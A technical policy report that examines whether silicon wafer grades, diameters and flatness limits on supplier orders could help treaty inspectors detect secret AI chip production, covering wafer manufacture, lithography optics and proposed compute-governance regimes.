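# Silicon wafer specifications as a sign of undeclared AI chip production

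## Wafers, chip types and the search for undeclared AI chip production

A silicon wafer is a thin, round slice of a single silicon crystal. Chipmakers build nearly all integrated circuits on wafers, with many chips on each, and most buy their wafers from specialist firms such as SUMCO in Japan and Siltronic in Germany. They order to a written specification that sets limits on the wafer's size, flatness, surface defects, added layers and crystal composition. Together, these limits define the wafer's grade. Data-centre processors and the chips that control car windows are usually made on different grades of wafer.

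The difference may matter to arms control. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would restrain advanced AI by controlling the specialised chips it needs. The effectiveness of such an agreement would depend on finding chips that a party makes in secret. A secret plant would need wafers, and if AI chips need a grade that few other chips need, inspectors who read a supplier's order book might detect the plant before it shipped any chips.

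### From crystal to wafer

Most wafers are made by the Czochralski process, which the equipment maker MKS describes on its technical page *Single Crystal Silicon Wafer Manufacturing*. An operator melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible inside a sealed chamber, touches a small seed crystal to the melt and draws it slowly upwards while it rotates. The silicon that freezes onto the seed continues its lattice, so the resulting ingot is a single crystal. The maker adds a trace of a dopant to set how well the crystal conducts. SUMCO's page on its American works, *Phoenix Plant*, lists boron, phosphorus, antimony and arsenic as the choices. Oxygen also unavoidably dissolves into the melt from the crucible wall.

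ROHM's *Semiconductor Basics*, a chipmaker's glossary, describes a second method, float zone, in which a heater melts a narrow band of a silicon rod and the band travels along the rod, held up by surface tension. No crucible touches the melt, so the crystal contains very little oxygen. The main customers for float-zone silicon are makers of high-voltage power devices.

Wire saws cut the ingot into slices, which are about 1 mm thick at SUMCO's Phoenix plant (a supplier's catalogue value for ingots up to 200 mm across). A diamond wheel rounds the edges, lapping with an abrasive evens out the thickness, and a final polish leaves a mirror finish. Kiel University's *Silicon Crystal Growth and Wafer Production*, a course text, describes wafer making as a closely guarded secret and puts the tight geometric tolerances first among its difficulties.

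The slice is now a polished wafer, and many buyers take it in this form. To make an epitaxial wafer, the supplier heats the polished wafer in a silicon-bearing gas, which deposits a thin, very pure layer of silicon that continues the crystal. To make an annealed wafer, the supplier bakes the polished wafer in hydrogen or argon to remove defects near the surface. Silicon-on-insulator wafers, a smaller market, have a thin film of oxide just below the top layer of silicon.

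### Three kinds of demand, and what an accelerator contains

Leading-edge logic means processor chips made with 7-nanometre-class or finer processes. (The nanometre figure is now a trade name for a generation and does not measure any one feature of the chip.) Memory means mainly DRAM, which holds data while a computer works on it, and flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Legacy chips are made with older processes, roughly 28 nanometres and coarser, and go into cars, appliances, chargers and factory controls. Under these definitions, processes around 16 or 14 nanometres are neither leading-edge nor legacy.

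An AI accelerator contains chips from more than one of these groups. Its package holds one or more large logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is made of DRAM chips with vertical wires running through them. In many designs, the logic chips and memory stacks sit on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense wiring that carries signals between them.

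The parts of an AI chip start from different types of wafer. In its annual figures, SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade and standards association, attributed the 2025 recovery in wafer shipments to AI, which had raised demand for advanced epitaxial wafers in logic and for polished wafers in HBM. Logic makers pay for the epitaxial layer mainly because it gives their transistors very pure silicon without crystal pits. The interposer usually carries wiring and no transistors, so a polished wafer of ordinary quality should be enough, though this is an inference.

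There is no single "accelerator wafer", so a complete production programme would appear as two or three streams of wafer orders, quite possibly from different companies. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count only three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), while the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic. A violator with stockpiled or smuggled HBM would need only the logic stream, so orders for epitaxial wafers are the natural place to look first.

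AI demand is also becoming less tied to particular wafers. In the second-quarter release from SEMI (2026), Ginji Yada of SUMCO, who chairs the association's group of silicon manufacturers, said AI-related demand was spreading beyond logic and memory to power devices and photonics. A firm that orders more wafers because of AI may therefore be making voltage regulators rather than logic or memory chips.

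### The order as a list of limits

A wafer order is in essence a form. The industry's model for it is SEMI's *Format for Silicon Wafer Specification Form for Order Entry* (SEMI M18), which has a field for each property of the wafer and standard codes so that suppliers and buyers can exchange the data between computers. Few entries are compulsory; diameter, crystal orientation, dopant and resistivity are among them. The buyer leaves blank whatever is of no interest and adds limits where the process needs them. SEMI now lists M18 as inactive, but it remains a fair picture of what an order contains. The fields most likely to separate one chip process from another are these:

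| Field | What the buyer specifies |
|---|---|
| Diameter | Up to 300 mm |
| Site flatness (SFQR) | The range of height deviations from a best-fit plane within one exposure-sized area |
| Nanotopography | Height variation of nanometres over lateral distances of roughly 0.2 to 20 mm |
| Surface defects | Particles, and crystal-originated pits, where a void in the crystal meets the surface |
| Epitaxial layer | Whether there is one, its thickness and its resistivity |
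| Interstitial oxygen | Oxygen atoms dissolved between silicon atoms, usually in parts per million atomic |

SEMI's *Specification for Polished Single Crystal Silicon Wafers* (SEMI M1), which dates from 1978 and was last revised in September 2024, provides standard values for many fields. The industry standardised wafer dimensions so that common equipment would work in many factories, which means an inspector cannot use those dimensions to tell the factories apart. M1 also contains guides to more demanding wafers, but they cover the 32, 22 and 16 nanometre generations, not the 7-nanometre class, where leading-edge logic begins.

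For those newer processes, the buyer and supplier agree on the limits and keep them confidential. Siltronic advertises that it tailors the crystal's properties and the wafer's surface to each customer's application. TrendForce's *SUMCO Delays Construction of Two Silicon Wafer Fabs Amid Market Shift* (2026) reports that SUMCO expects quality requirements to become stricter beyond the 2-nanometre generation.

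An outsider therefore works with several kinds of figures, some more authoritative than others. A limit published in a standard applies to anyone who orders to that standard. A catalogue value describes what one supplier offers. Roadmap forecasts record what industry committees thought a future process would need, sometimes many years before anyone built it, and estimates are inferred from physics or trade data. The limits actually in force are in the contracts, which an inspectorate would have to negotiate to see.

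The everyday names for grades are not enough to identify a wafer's specifications. "Prime" denotes the best quality, but according to the reference page of the BYU Cleanroom, a laboratory at Brigham Young University, prime wafers vary. Chip factories, or fabs, also buy test wafers and reclaimed wafers, for which SEMI has separate standards, to set up and check their machines. These wafers do not become products, but they appear in the same order books as the wafers that do.

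### Proposals to watch what fabs buy

Nuclear inspectors learned the value of monitoring purchases partly from past failures. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an earlier system of nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The later nuclear deal with Iran included a procurement channel, which required Iran to notify the UN Security Council and get its approval before a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Inspectors looking for uranium enrichment can also detect, from some distance, the particles that centrifuges scatter. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so inspectors would have to rely more on monitoring purchases.

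In an appendix that Baker says is an illustration and not a policy suggestion, he describes ways a party might produce AI chips in secret. The party might declare its chip-making machines but under-report their output. Inspectors would then check the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of "chip manufacturing materials", put instruments on the machines and check shipments at the gate. If the party hid extra machines inside a declared fab, inspectors would also check procurement for machines and search for secret rooms. If it built a whole fab in secret, inspectors would have no known buyer to examine, so they would monitor suppliers' sales, use satellites to look for construction and inspect suspicious sites.

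Baker does not single out wafers, but they are an obvious candidate among those materials, and how inspectors would use their grade depends on whether the fab is declared. At a declared fab, inspectors know the buyer and roughly what its lines can make. They would mostly compare the number of wafers going in with the number of chips coming out, and use the grade to help assign wafers to lines. With a secret fab, they might have only an unfamiliar company name in a supplier's ledger. They would then have to infer from the grade whether the company makes AI processors or parts for household appliances.

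*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text on chip production. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that favours a halt to the most advanced AI development. Article VI of the draft treaty would have a technical body monitor AI chip factories and "key inputs to chip production". Monitoring would start at the fabrication of both HBM and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach declared data centres. Production would stop where monitoring is not feasible. The paper suggests that a good start would be to monitor HBM, logic fabrication and the later steps, together with EUV lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by the Dutch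 firm ASML. The draft leaves the definitions of facilities, chips and hardware to future annexes.

Scher and colleagues expect little spillover onto other products, because inspectors can tell a current AI chip from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for matrix multiplication. This works for finished chips, but a blank wafer has neither feature, so any evidence of its future use has to come from its grade.

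Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) come closest to the subject in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, where they name silicon wafers as an example of the material inputs that authorities might restrict. They rate the technological readiness of equipment and material controls as "medium", meaning that such controls would take significant effort in practice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers log every wafer batch on a tamper-proof ledger, with SEMI helping to standardise the reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits at fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories that included manufacturing equipment, fab inspections and chip tracking, but not materials.

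None of these proposals names a wafer grade or specifies a diameter, surface layer or flatness limit that should draw an inspector's attention.

One possible reason is that there are better things to monitor. The supply chain is narrow at several points, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve this concentration because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build unseen. If they are right, the more immediate danger is misuse of known fabs. Wafer records could help detect that misuse, but the delivery address on a wafer order may not be the place where the wafer becomes a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two buildings of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC connected by an automated overhead track that moves wafers between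 them. The buildings effectively operate as one fab, but US export controls treat them as two and place restrictions on one that do not apply to the other.

### Two tests for a specification

To judge whether a wafer specification could serve as a warning sign, one can ask whether AI chip production would always need it and whether other production would need it too.

The first test is whether AI chips require a particular wafer grade. If they do, inspectors can rule out any buyer who never obtains it, but if another grade would work, a lack of orders doesn't rule anyone out. The second test is whether ordinary chipmakers also order that grade in bulk. If they do, an order is weak evidence that any one of them is making undeclared AI chips.

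Bayes' rule gives the odds that a buyer is a hidden AI chip producer once inspectors have seen its order. These are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability that a hidden producer would order the grade divided by the probability that another buyer would. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability is 1 in 1,000. If every hidden producer and half of all other buyers would order the grade, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to about 1 in 500. If every hidden producer but only one in fifty other buyers would order it, the ratio is 50 and the probability rises to about 1 in 21, which might justify a visit. If hidden producers would order a substitute instead half the time, and still only one in fifty other buyers would order the grade, the probability is about 1 in 41.

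Nuclear controls make a similar distinction. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling weapons-usable material, whereas other regimes also cover dual-use goods, which have many legitimate buyers. A wafer grade needed only for AI chips would resemble the specially designed equipment. If phones and laptops used the same grade, it would be a dual-use good, and inspectors would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

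The second test looks harder to pass. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC makes both a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, and an AI accelerator, the Ascend 910B, in the 7-nanometre class, and it is not obvious why it would order different wafers for the two. The same difficulty applies to memory. Commenting on the first quarter of 2026, SEMI (2026) suggested that weak phone and PC shipments might reflect tighter memory supply caused by decisions to allocate memory to HBM. If HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production lines, they may well start from the same wafers.

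## Why immersion and EUV lithography tie advanced chips to 300 mm wafers

Diameter is the simplest specification on a wafer order and the easiest to check. High-volume chipmaking mostly uses wafers 200 mm or 300 mm across, and every commercial fab that makes leading-edge logic uses 300 mm wafers. Lithography ties these chips to the larger size. In this step, a machine called a scanner projects a circuit pattern onto the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

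### What the optics require

In a single exposure, a scanner can print lines down to a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. In air, NA stays below 1. A dry scanner with 193 nm light and an NA of 0.93 has a resolution limit of about 52 nm. ASML's catalogue page *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* lists a working resolution of 65 nm for one such scanner.

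Immersion lithography allows a higher NA by putting water between the lens and the wafer. *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005) reported an increase from 0.93 to 1.2, for chips of the 45-nanometre generation. A year later ASML (2006) reached 1.35, which it described as near the practical limit for water. At that NA the finest possible resolution is 36 nm, and today's immersion scanners are listed at 38 nm. EUV lithography instead shortens the wavelength, to 13.5 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nm for the standard machines.

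A higher NA also narrows the depth of focus, which makes wafer flatness more important, but the formula has no term for the wafer's diameter. A scanner exposes one rectangular field at a time, at most 26 by 33 mm, and then moves to the next. Nikon's *NSR-S636E*, an immersion scanner for 300 mm wafers, has the same maximum field as its *NSR-S215D*, a dry scanner that customers can order for 200 mm wafers. The optics therefore don't require a 300 mm wafer. The tie to that size comes from the machinery that carries the wafer and from toolmakers' judgement that too few customers would want an advanced scanner for smaller wafers.

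### What fixes a tool to one diameter

Each wafer diameter needs its own chuck, which holds the wafer on the scanner's fast-moving stage. The chuck grips the wafer by suction or, in EUV machines, which operate in a vacuum, by electrostatic force. A 200 mm wafer on a 300 mm suction chuck would leave more than half of the gripping surface open to the air. The fit is more critical in immersion scanners because the film of water passes over the wafer's edge when the scanner prints the outermost fields. The chuck therefore needs a surrounding rim that is level with the wafer and separated from it by only a narrow gap.

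The robots that load and centre the wafer, and the boxes it travels in, also have to suit its size. Fabs for 300 mm wafers generally use sealed pods that open at the front, while many 200 mm fabs use open cassettes. For example, CAE Online's second-hand listing *Used ASML XT 1250 #9191912 for sale* describes a dry 193 nm scanner set up for 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. The listed configuration has a kit for 25-wafer open cassettes and an interface to a named model of track, but no door sensor for sealed pods.

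The track is a separate machine, joined to the scanner, that coats the wafer with resist, bakes it and develops the printed pattern. Immersion lithography was developed with 300 mm tracks from the start. According to *Albany NanoTech Pioneers 193nm Immersion Lithography R&D* (2004), the research partners in Albany, New York, worked on a 300 mm platform that joined an ASML scanner to a Tokyo Electron track. The wafer then goes to etch and deposition tools, which treat its whole surface at once in chambers whose gas flow and heating engineers tune to one diameter. A fab that wanted to put 200 mm wafers through an immersion scanner would have to adapt the track and the etch and deposition tools as well as the scanner.

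A scanner is easy to convert between wafer diameters only if its maker designed it for that. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* page, customers can switch this scanner, which prints coarse layers, between the two diameters with less than a week of downtime.

### Which scanners take which wafers

Nikon is ASML's main rival in immersion scanners. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* covers its current deep ultraviolet scanners, both dry and immersion, and Nikon's *Lineup* does the same for Nikon. GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment* catalogues older ASML models. Nikon's *NSR-S625E* describes a second immersion scanner, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* describes an EUV machine that exposes 300 mm wafers. The table sorts models by the wafer diameters in these catalogue entries.

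| Type of scanner | Wavelength | For 200 mm and 300 mm | For 300 mm, with no mention of 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, mercury lamp (i-line) | 365 nm | ASML XT:400L, XT:400M; Nikon NSR-SF155 | |
| Dry, krypton fluoride laser (KrF) | 248 nm | ASML XT:860N; Nikon NSR-S215D | ASML XT:860M, NXT:870, NXT:870B |
| Dry, argon fluoride laser (ArF) | 193 nm | XT:1450G, an older ASML model in the GlobalSpec catalogue | ASML XT:1460K |
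| Immersion (ArF) | 193 nm | None | ASML NXT:1980Fi, NXT:2050i; Nikon NSR-S636E, NSR-S625E |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | None | ASML NXE:3600D |

The last column needs care because a machine may take smaller wafers even if its page mentions only 300 mm. ASML introduced a 200 mm version of its XT scanners in 2016 for makers of car, industrial and connected-device chips, and it says the XT family handles both sizes at all three dry wavelengths. The XT:1460K may therefore be available for 200 mm too. Neither ASML nor Nikon offers a 200 mm version of its immersion scanners, and Nikon's specification table lists 300 mm as the only wafer size.

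ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* gives no wafer diameter for the newest EUV machine. But ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* says that the standard EUV machine it describes shares its lower module, including the wafer handler, with the EXE platform. Both machines therefore almost certainly use 300 mm wafers, though this is an inference.

There are a few exceptions. CAE Online's *Used ASML Twinscan XT2 1700FI #293620719 for sale* lists a 2007 immersion scanner configured for 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, with open cassettes and a track interface marked 300/200. The sales text that follows the configuration is unreliable, since it claims a throughput of millions of wafers an hour, and GlobalSpec lists the same model as a 300 mm tool. Still, if the configuration is right, someone once set up a production-class immersion scanner for 200 mm wafers. RIT's *Excimer Immersion Microstepper XIS193 / 248* describes a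 small laboratory tool with a 200 mm stage and an NA of up to 1.35, which can test resists and lenses but is not a production machine.

Immersion lithography is tied to 300 mm wafers by industry practice, and a determined party could in principle adapt a few machines to another wafer size. No EUV machine is known to use another size.

### Why the industry settled on 300 mm

A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer. Many process steps take about as long for either size, so each step yields more chips. Even a scanner, which has to expose the larger wafer field by field, processes more silicon per hour at 300 mm. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N* lists rates of 260 wafers an hour at 300 mm and 275 at 200 mm, so the larger size gives 2.1 times as much silicon per hour. In Thomasnet's *Spansion Reaches Significant Milestone at Industry's First 300mm NOR Wafer Fab*, the analyst Jim Handy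 put the usual cost saving of a 300 mm fab at about 30 percent.

Large chips gain more from 300 mm wafers than small chips do, because they leave more unusable area around the edge of a round wafer. A common approximation for the number of whole chips of area S on a wafer of diameter d is πd²/4S − πd/√(2S). For a chip that fills the entire 26 by 33 mm field, it gives about 60 chips on a 300 mm wafer and 21 on a 200 mm wafer, a ratio of 2.8. The logic chips in AI accelerators are often close to that size, so a hidden producer would have a stronger reason than most chipmakers to use 300 mm wafers, even if it could get immersion scanners for both wafer sizes.

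Moving up to 450 mm would have multiplied the area by 2.25 again. Nikon (2015) announced that it had installed the first 450 mm immersion scanner at SUNY Polytechnic Institute in Albany. By then ASML had suspended its own 450 mm work, and the industry's joint programme wound down soon afterwards. The usual explanation is cost, since toolmakers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the fab for a handful of customers while also paying to develop EUV. Because scanners expose wafers field by field, the larger size would also have saved least in lithography, one of the most expensive steps.

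### How much of the industry uses 300 mm wafers

Inspectors who knew only the wafer diameter could set aside the whole 200 mm industry. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) tracks more than 348 fabs and lines and projects their capacity at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026.

Leading-edge logic is a small part of 300 mm capacity. SEMI (2025) put capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, and forecast 982,000 for 2025, 1.16 million for 2026 and 1.4 million for 2028. It expected total 300 mm capacity to grow by 7% a year from 2024 to 2028, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month. That rate implies about 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and 9.7 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is probably about right, since SEMI (2023) had forecast 9.6 million. The advanced share is then roughly 10% in 2024, 12% in 2026 and 13% in 2028.

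Memory accounts for much more. SEMI (2026) projected 300 mm memory capacity of 4.1 million wafers a month for 2026. Combining the forecasts gives an approximate breakdown, on the assumption that SEMI's figure for 7 nanometres and below contains no memory:

| Use of 300 mm wafers, 2026 | Million wafers a month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Processes at 7 nanometres and below (SEMI forecast) | 1.16 | 12% |
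| Memory (SEMI forecast) | 4.1 | 42% |
| Everything else (estimate, by subtraction) | 4.4 | 46% |

The last row includes older logic, image sensors and power devices. SEMI named power chips, memory and contract manufacturing among the main drivers of 300 mm growth. It expected China to hold a quarter of 300 mm capacity in 2026, mostly in mature processes.

The newer, third-quarter edition of SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects that total capacity will grow 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. That would bring the 2028 total to about 11.3 million, slightly above the older forecast. The public summary does not break capacity down by process generation, so the 2025 figures remain the best available publicly for the 7-nanometre class. They may well be too low now, because AI demand has grown so much since.

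### Who else uses the same scanners

A buyer's immersion scanners are poor evidence that its 300 mm wafers are for advanced logic. *Integrating immersion lithography in 45-nm logic manufacturing* (Benndorf, Warrick and colleagues, 2007) reports that dry scanners generally handled the critical layers of 65-nanometre chips at the time, and that manufacturers were examining immersion for the 45-nanometre generation. Fabs still make legacy chips of the 45- to 28-nanometre generations in bulk. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes a current immersion scanner that chipmakers use in both advanced and mature processes. Coarser chips on 300 mm wafers may not need immersion at all, since many dry scanners also take wafers of that size.

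EUV is more selective than immersion lithography, but DRAM makers use it as well. ASML lists the NXE:3600D for 5- and 3-nanometre logic and leading-edge DRAM, and also lists the NXE:3800E and EXE:5200B for both logic and DRAM. All three HBM producers now print some DRAM layers with EUV. That DRAM goes into phones, laptops and ordinary servers as well as accelerators.

EUV is not required either. SMIC made its 7-nanometre-class phone and AI processors with immersion alone, because export controls have kept EUV machines out of China. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also did not use EUV. Immersion scanners can produce such fine features through multiple patterning. With a half-pitch of 38 nm, one immersion exposure can place lines about 76 nm apart, whereas the finest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip is around 40 nm apart (a published figure for TSMC's process). The fab therefore prints lines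 at the wide spacing, coats their side walls with a thin film and etches away the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for each line, at half the spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* advertises an immersion scanner for this kind of work on 300 mm wafers.

Each round of patterning adds deposition and etch steps and another chance of misalignment, so the method is slow and costly, but it is unclear how small the features it produces can get. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have outlined a route to chips below 3 nanometres using only deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, though this is a plan and is not in production. Even so, a treaty body that watched only owners of EUV machines would miss a producer that already makes advanced chips without them. Wafer diameter is a more reliable sign in this case, because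 both the EUV and DUV routes to leading-edge logic use 300 mm wafers.

### What a 300 mm order proves

An order for 300 mm wafers shows that the buyer has, or expects to have, access to equipment for that size, but not that it has an immersion scanner, let alone that it makes processors. The order therefore raises the odds of hidden AI chip production only slightly. SEMI's two reports cover 424 fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers and about 348 for 200 mm, so around 55% of these facilities would order the larger size anyway. If a hidden AI chip producer would always order 300 mm wafers, an order multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 550. Including fabs that use even smaller wafers would raise that factor a little.

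The absence of orders for 300 mm wafers is stronger evidence than their presence. A company that obtains only 200 mm wafers, from any source, is almost certainly not making leading-edge logic in volume, and inspectors could leave it alone unless they had reason to suspect a converted scanner. If a firm that has declared only 200 mm lines starts buying 300 mm wafers, it has unreported equipment, is building a new line or is buying for someone else. The explanation will often be innocent, since makers of power chips are also moving to 300 mm, but inspectors would have a specific question to ask the firm.

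## Flatness and nanotopography

Most 300 mm wafers become memory or older chips, so inspectors would need some property besides diameter to narrow the search. Flatness is a natural candidate because a scanner prints a sharp pattern only within a thin range of heights, and advanced scanners generally have a thinner range than old ones. If leading-edge logic needed far flatter wafers than other chips do, a tight flatness limit would make an order stand out.

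### Measures of wafer shape

A 300 mm wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, and the height errors that matter in a fab range from a few to a few hundred nanometres. Wafer makers use several measures of these errors because a scanner can correct only some of them. The made-up readings below show how the measures differ. They give the height of the front surface along two stretches of one radius when the back surface is perfectly flat.

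| Near the centre: distance out (mm) | Height (nm) | Deviation from best-fit line (nm) | Near the edge: distance out (mm) | Height (nm) | Deviation from best-fit line (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | +10 | 124 | 405 | −15 |
| 6 | 155 | −5 | 130 | 410 | 0 |
| 12 | 190 | −10 | 136 | 420 | +20 |
| 18 | 235 | −5 | 142 | 410 | +20 |
| 24 | 290 | +10 | 148 | 355 | −25 |

The crudest measure is the range of thickness over the whole wafer, known as GBIR (global backside ideal range). If these ten readings covered the wafer, its GBIR would be 420 − 130 = 290 nm.

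Most of that range is harmless because the scanner adjusts the wafer's height and tilt as it exposes each field. Near the centre the heights span 160 nm, but nearly all of this is a steady slope. Subtracting the best-fit line leaves deviations from −10 to +10 nm, so the site flatness (SFQR) is 20 nm. A real instrument fits a plane to many readings in a rectangular site.

The same wafer usually gets a worse flatness figure when it is measured over larger sites, so a flatness limit means little unless the order also gives the site size. ITRS's *Front End Processes* (2007) uses sites of 26 by 8 mm, close to the slit of light that a scanner sweeps across each field. It is a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in which industry committees forecast what future chips would need. In *Starting Materials and Functional Layers for The 2005 International Technology Roadmap*,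 Huff, Myers and colleagues (2005) considered sites of 25 by 25 mm the relevant ones.

Near the rim, polishing removes too much silicon and the surface curves downwards. Edge-sector flatness (ESFQR) applies the same calculation to fan-shaped sectors around the rim. The edge readings in the table give an ESFQR of 20 + 25 = 45 nm. *Flat epitaxial wafer having minimal thickness variation* (2026), a US patent, divides the rim into 72 sectors of 5 degrees each, excludes the outermost millimetre and reports the worst sector. Flatness near the edge matters because the outer 30 mm of a 300 mm wafer holds 36% of its area.

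Two other measures describe the curve itself. The roll-off amount (ROA) is how far the surface drops below a line extended outwards from the flatter silicon. In the example, a line through the readings at 124 and 136 mm would reach 435 nm at 148 mm. The surface there is at 355 nm, so the ROA is 80 nm. ZDD, the double derivative of height, is the rate at which the slope changes. From the last three readings, it is (420 − 2 × 410 + 355) / 6² = −1.25 nm/mm². Real instruments take readings much closer together and nearer the rim, where the curve is sharper, so their ZDD values are often in the tens or hundreds.

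Wafers with flatter edges are more easily marked during handling. Hu, Lai and colleagues, in *Prediction of Wafer Handling-Induced Point Defects in 300 mm Silicon Wafer Manufacturing*, examined 1,000 polished wafers that a common measuring instrument had held upright by their edges. The grippers marked every wafer whose ZDD at a radius of 149.2 mm was above −954 nm/mm² and none whose ZDD was below −1,235 nm/mm², because a steeply curved rim kept them away from the front surface. The marks did not depend on ESFQR, so the two edge measures are not interchangeable.

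SEMI publishes a separate test method for each of the three edge measures and may add more measures. According to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer NA TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2024), European members proposed an "edge roundness" metric because the existing edge-shape parameters do not cover the transition between the flat surface and the edge.

### How much height error the optics allow

The depth of focus follows from the geometry of the light. Rays reach the wafer as a cone and produce a sharp image at the point where they meet. Suppose the surface lies a distance δ beyond that point. A ray along the axis of the cone travels an extra δ, while one at the cone's edge, at an angle θ to the axis, falls behind by the equivalent of δ(1 − cos θ). In a medium of refractive index n, the two are out of step by nδ(1 − cos θ). Under a rule of thumb that goes back to the physicist Lord Rayleigh, the image stays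 acceptable as long as this mismatch is no more than a quarter of the wavelength. Allowing the same error on both sides of best focus gives a total depth of

D = λ / (2n(1 − cos θ)), where sin θ = NA/n

For an immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35, n is about 1.44 (the value for water), so sin θ is 0.94 and cos θ is 0.35. The depth is then 193 / (2 × 1.44 × 0.65), or about 103 nm. A standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33 in a vacuum, has a depth of about 120 nm. Its wavelength is one-fourteenth as long, but its cone of light is much narrower, so the rays stay in phase over a slightly greater distance.

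The wafer cannot use all of this depth. Other sources of error share it, and an illustrative budget for the standard EUV machine might look like this:

- 30 nm for the resist, since the image has to be sharp at both the top and the bottom of the film
- 20 nm for topography, meaning steps that earlier layers have left on the chip
- 56 nm for the tool, including errors in its height sensors, stage and lens
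- 42 nm for the flatness of the wafer

The resist and the topography take up depth of focus in every field, so their shares add directly. Errors from the tool and the wafer are largely independent and rarely reach their worst values together, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(56² + 42²) = 70 nm. The total is 30 + 20 + 70 = 120 nm. Fabs keep their real budgets secret, so these shares are estimates chosen to add up to the total.

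This budget allots 35% of the depth to the wafer, and the next table applies that fraction to other scanners. All the values in the table are estimates, because the depths come from the formula and the wafer shares come from the illustrative budget.

| Type of scanner | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Total depth of focus (nm) | Wafer's share at 35% (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, krypton fluoride laser | 248 | 0.80 | 310 | 109 |
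| Dry, argon fluoride laser | 193 | 0.93 | 153 | 53 |
| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 103 | 36 |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 | 0.33 | 120 | 42 |
| EUV, newest | 13.5 | 0.55 | 41 | 14 |

Focus alone therefore does not require a fab to use flatter wafers when it moves from immersion to standard EUV. ITRS's *Front End Processes* (2011) supports this. It forecast that EUV would change the flatness requirement and described the roadmap's existing figures as "sufficient, or possibly overstated", depending on the NA.

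The formula may overstate EUV's usable depth of focus. A 13 nm line can tolerate a smaller change in width than a 38 nm line, so the same focus error does more damage to it. EUV light also strikes the mask at an angle, and the thickness of the mask's pattern makes different shapes focus at slightly different heights. Both effects reduce the usable depth below 120 nm. But immersion resists are usually thicker than EUV resists, which reduces the usable depth for immersion below 103 nm as well. These corrections might make EUV's depth the smaller of the two, but the difference is unlikely to be large enough for inspectors to detect from an order form.

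Flatness is a weaker warning sign when the comparison is with older chips. Many legacy fabs also use immersion scanners, often with the same NA of 1.35 as a fab making 7-nanometre-class chips, and so have the same depth of focus. A legacy fab can tolerate somewhat larger errors because its lines are wider, but it has nearly as much reason to buy flat wafers. Focus requirements therefore separate chips that need immersion or EUV from chips that need neither.

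The newest EUV machines would be easier to recognise from a buyer's wafer specifications. Their depth of focus is 41 nm, which leaves perhaps 14 nm for unevenness in the wafer, less than half of what immersion machines allow. Very few buyers would need site flatness that tight, though they would include DRAM makers as well as logic makers.

### What EUV adds besides focus

The electrostatic clamp in an EUV machine pulls the wafer down onto thousands of tiny pins. This flattens a warped wafer but cannot remove thickness variations, which reappear on the front surface. A particle trapped between a pin and the back of the wafer also pushes up the silicon above it. If 100 nm of the particle's height remains after clamping, the bump is more than twice the wafer's share of the EUV budget.

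Suction chucks have pins too, so back-side particles are an old problem. The 2007 and 2011 editions of the ITRS, published years before fabs used EUV in volume production, left them out of the flatness requirements because chipmakers had said in a survey that the effect was not significant. The particles can do more harm in EUV, because one that sticks to the clamp can spoil wafer after wafer until someone cleans the clamp, which may require breaking the vacuum. A buyer with EUV machines therefore has a good reason to set strict limits on back-side particles. But a fab can also clean the backs of its wafers just before exposure, so an order without such limits is only weak evidence that the buyer doesn't use EUV.

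The wafer's behaviour on the chuck is also hard to specify in an order. Huff and colleagues considered it practically impossible for suppliers to test every wafer while clamped, because fabs used so many kinds of chuck and the chucks wore with use. Suppliers therefore measure an unclamped wafer and calculate how flat it would be on an ideal chuck.

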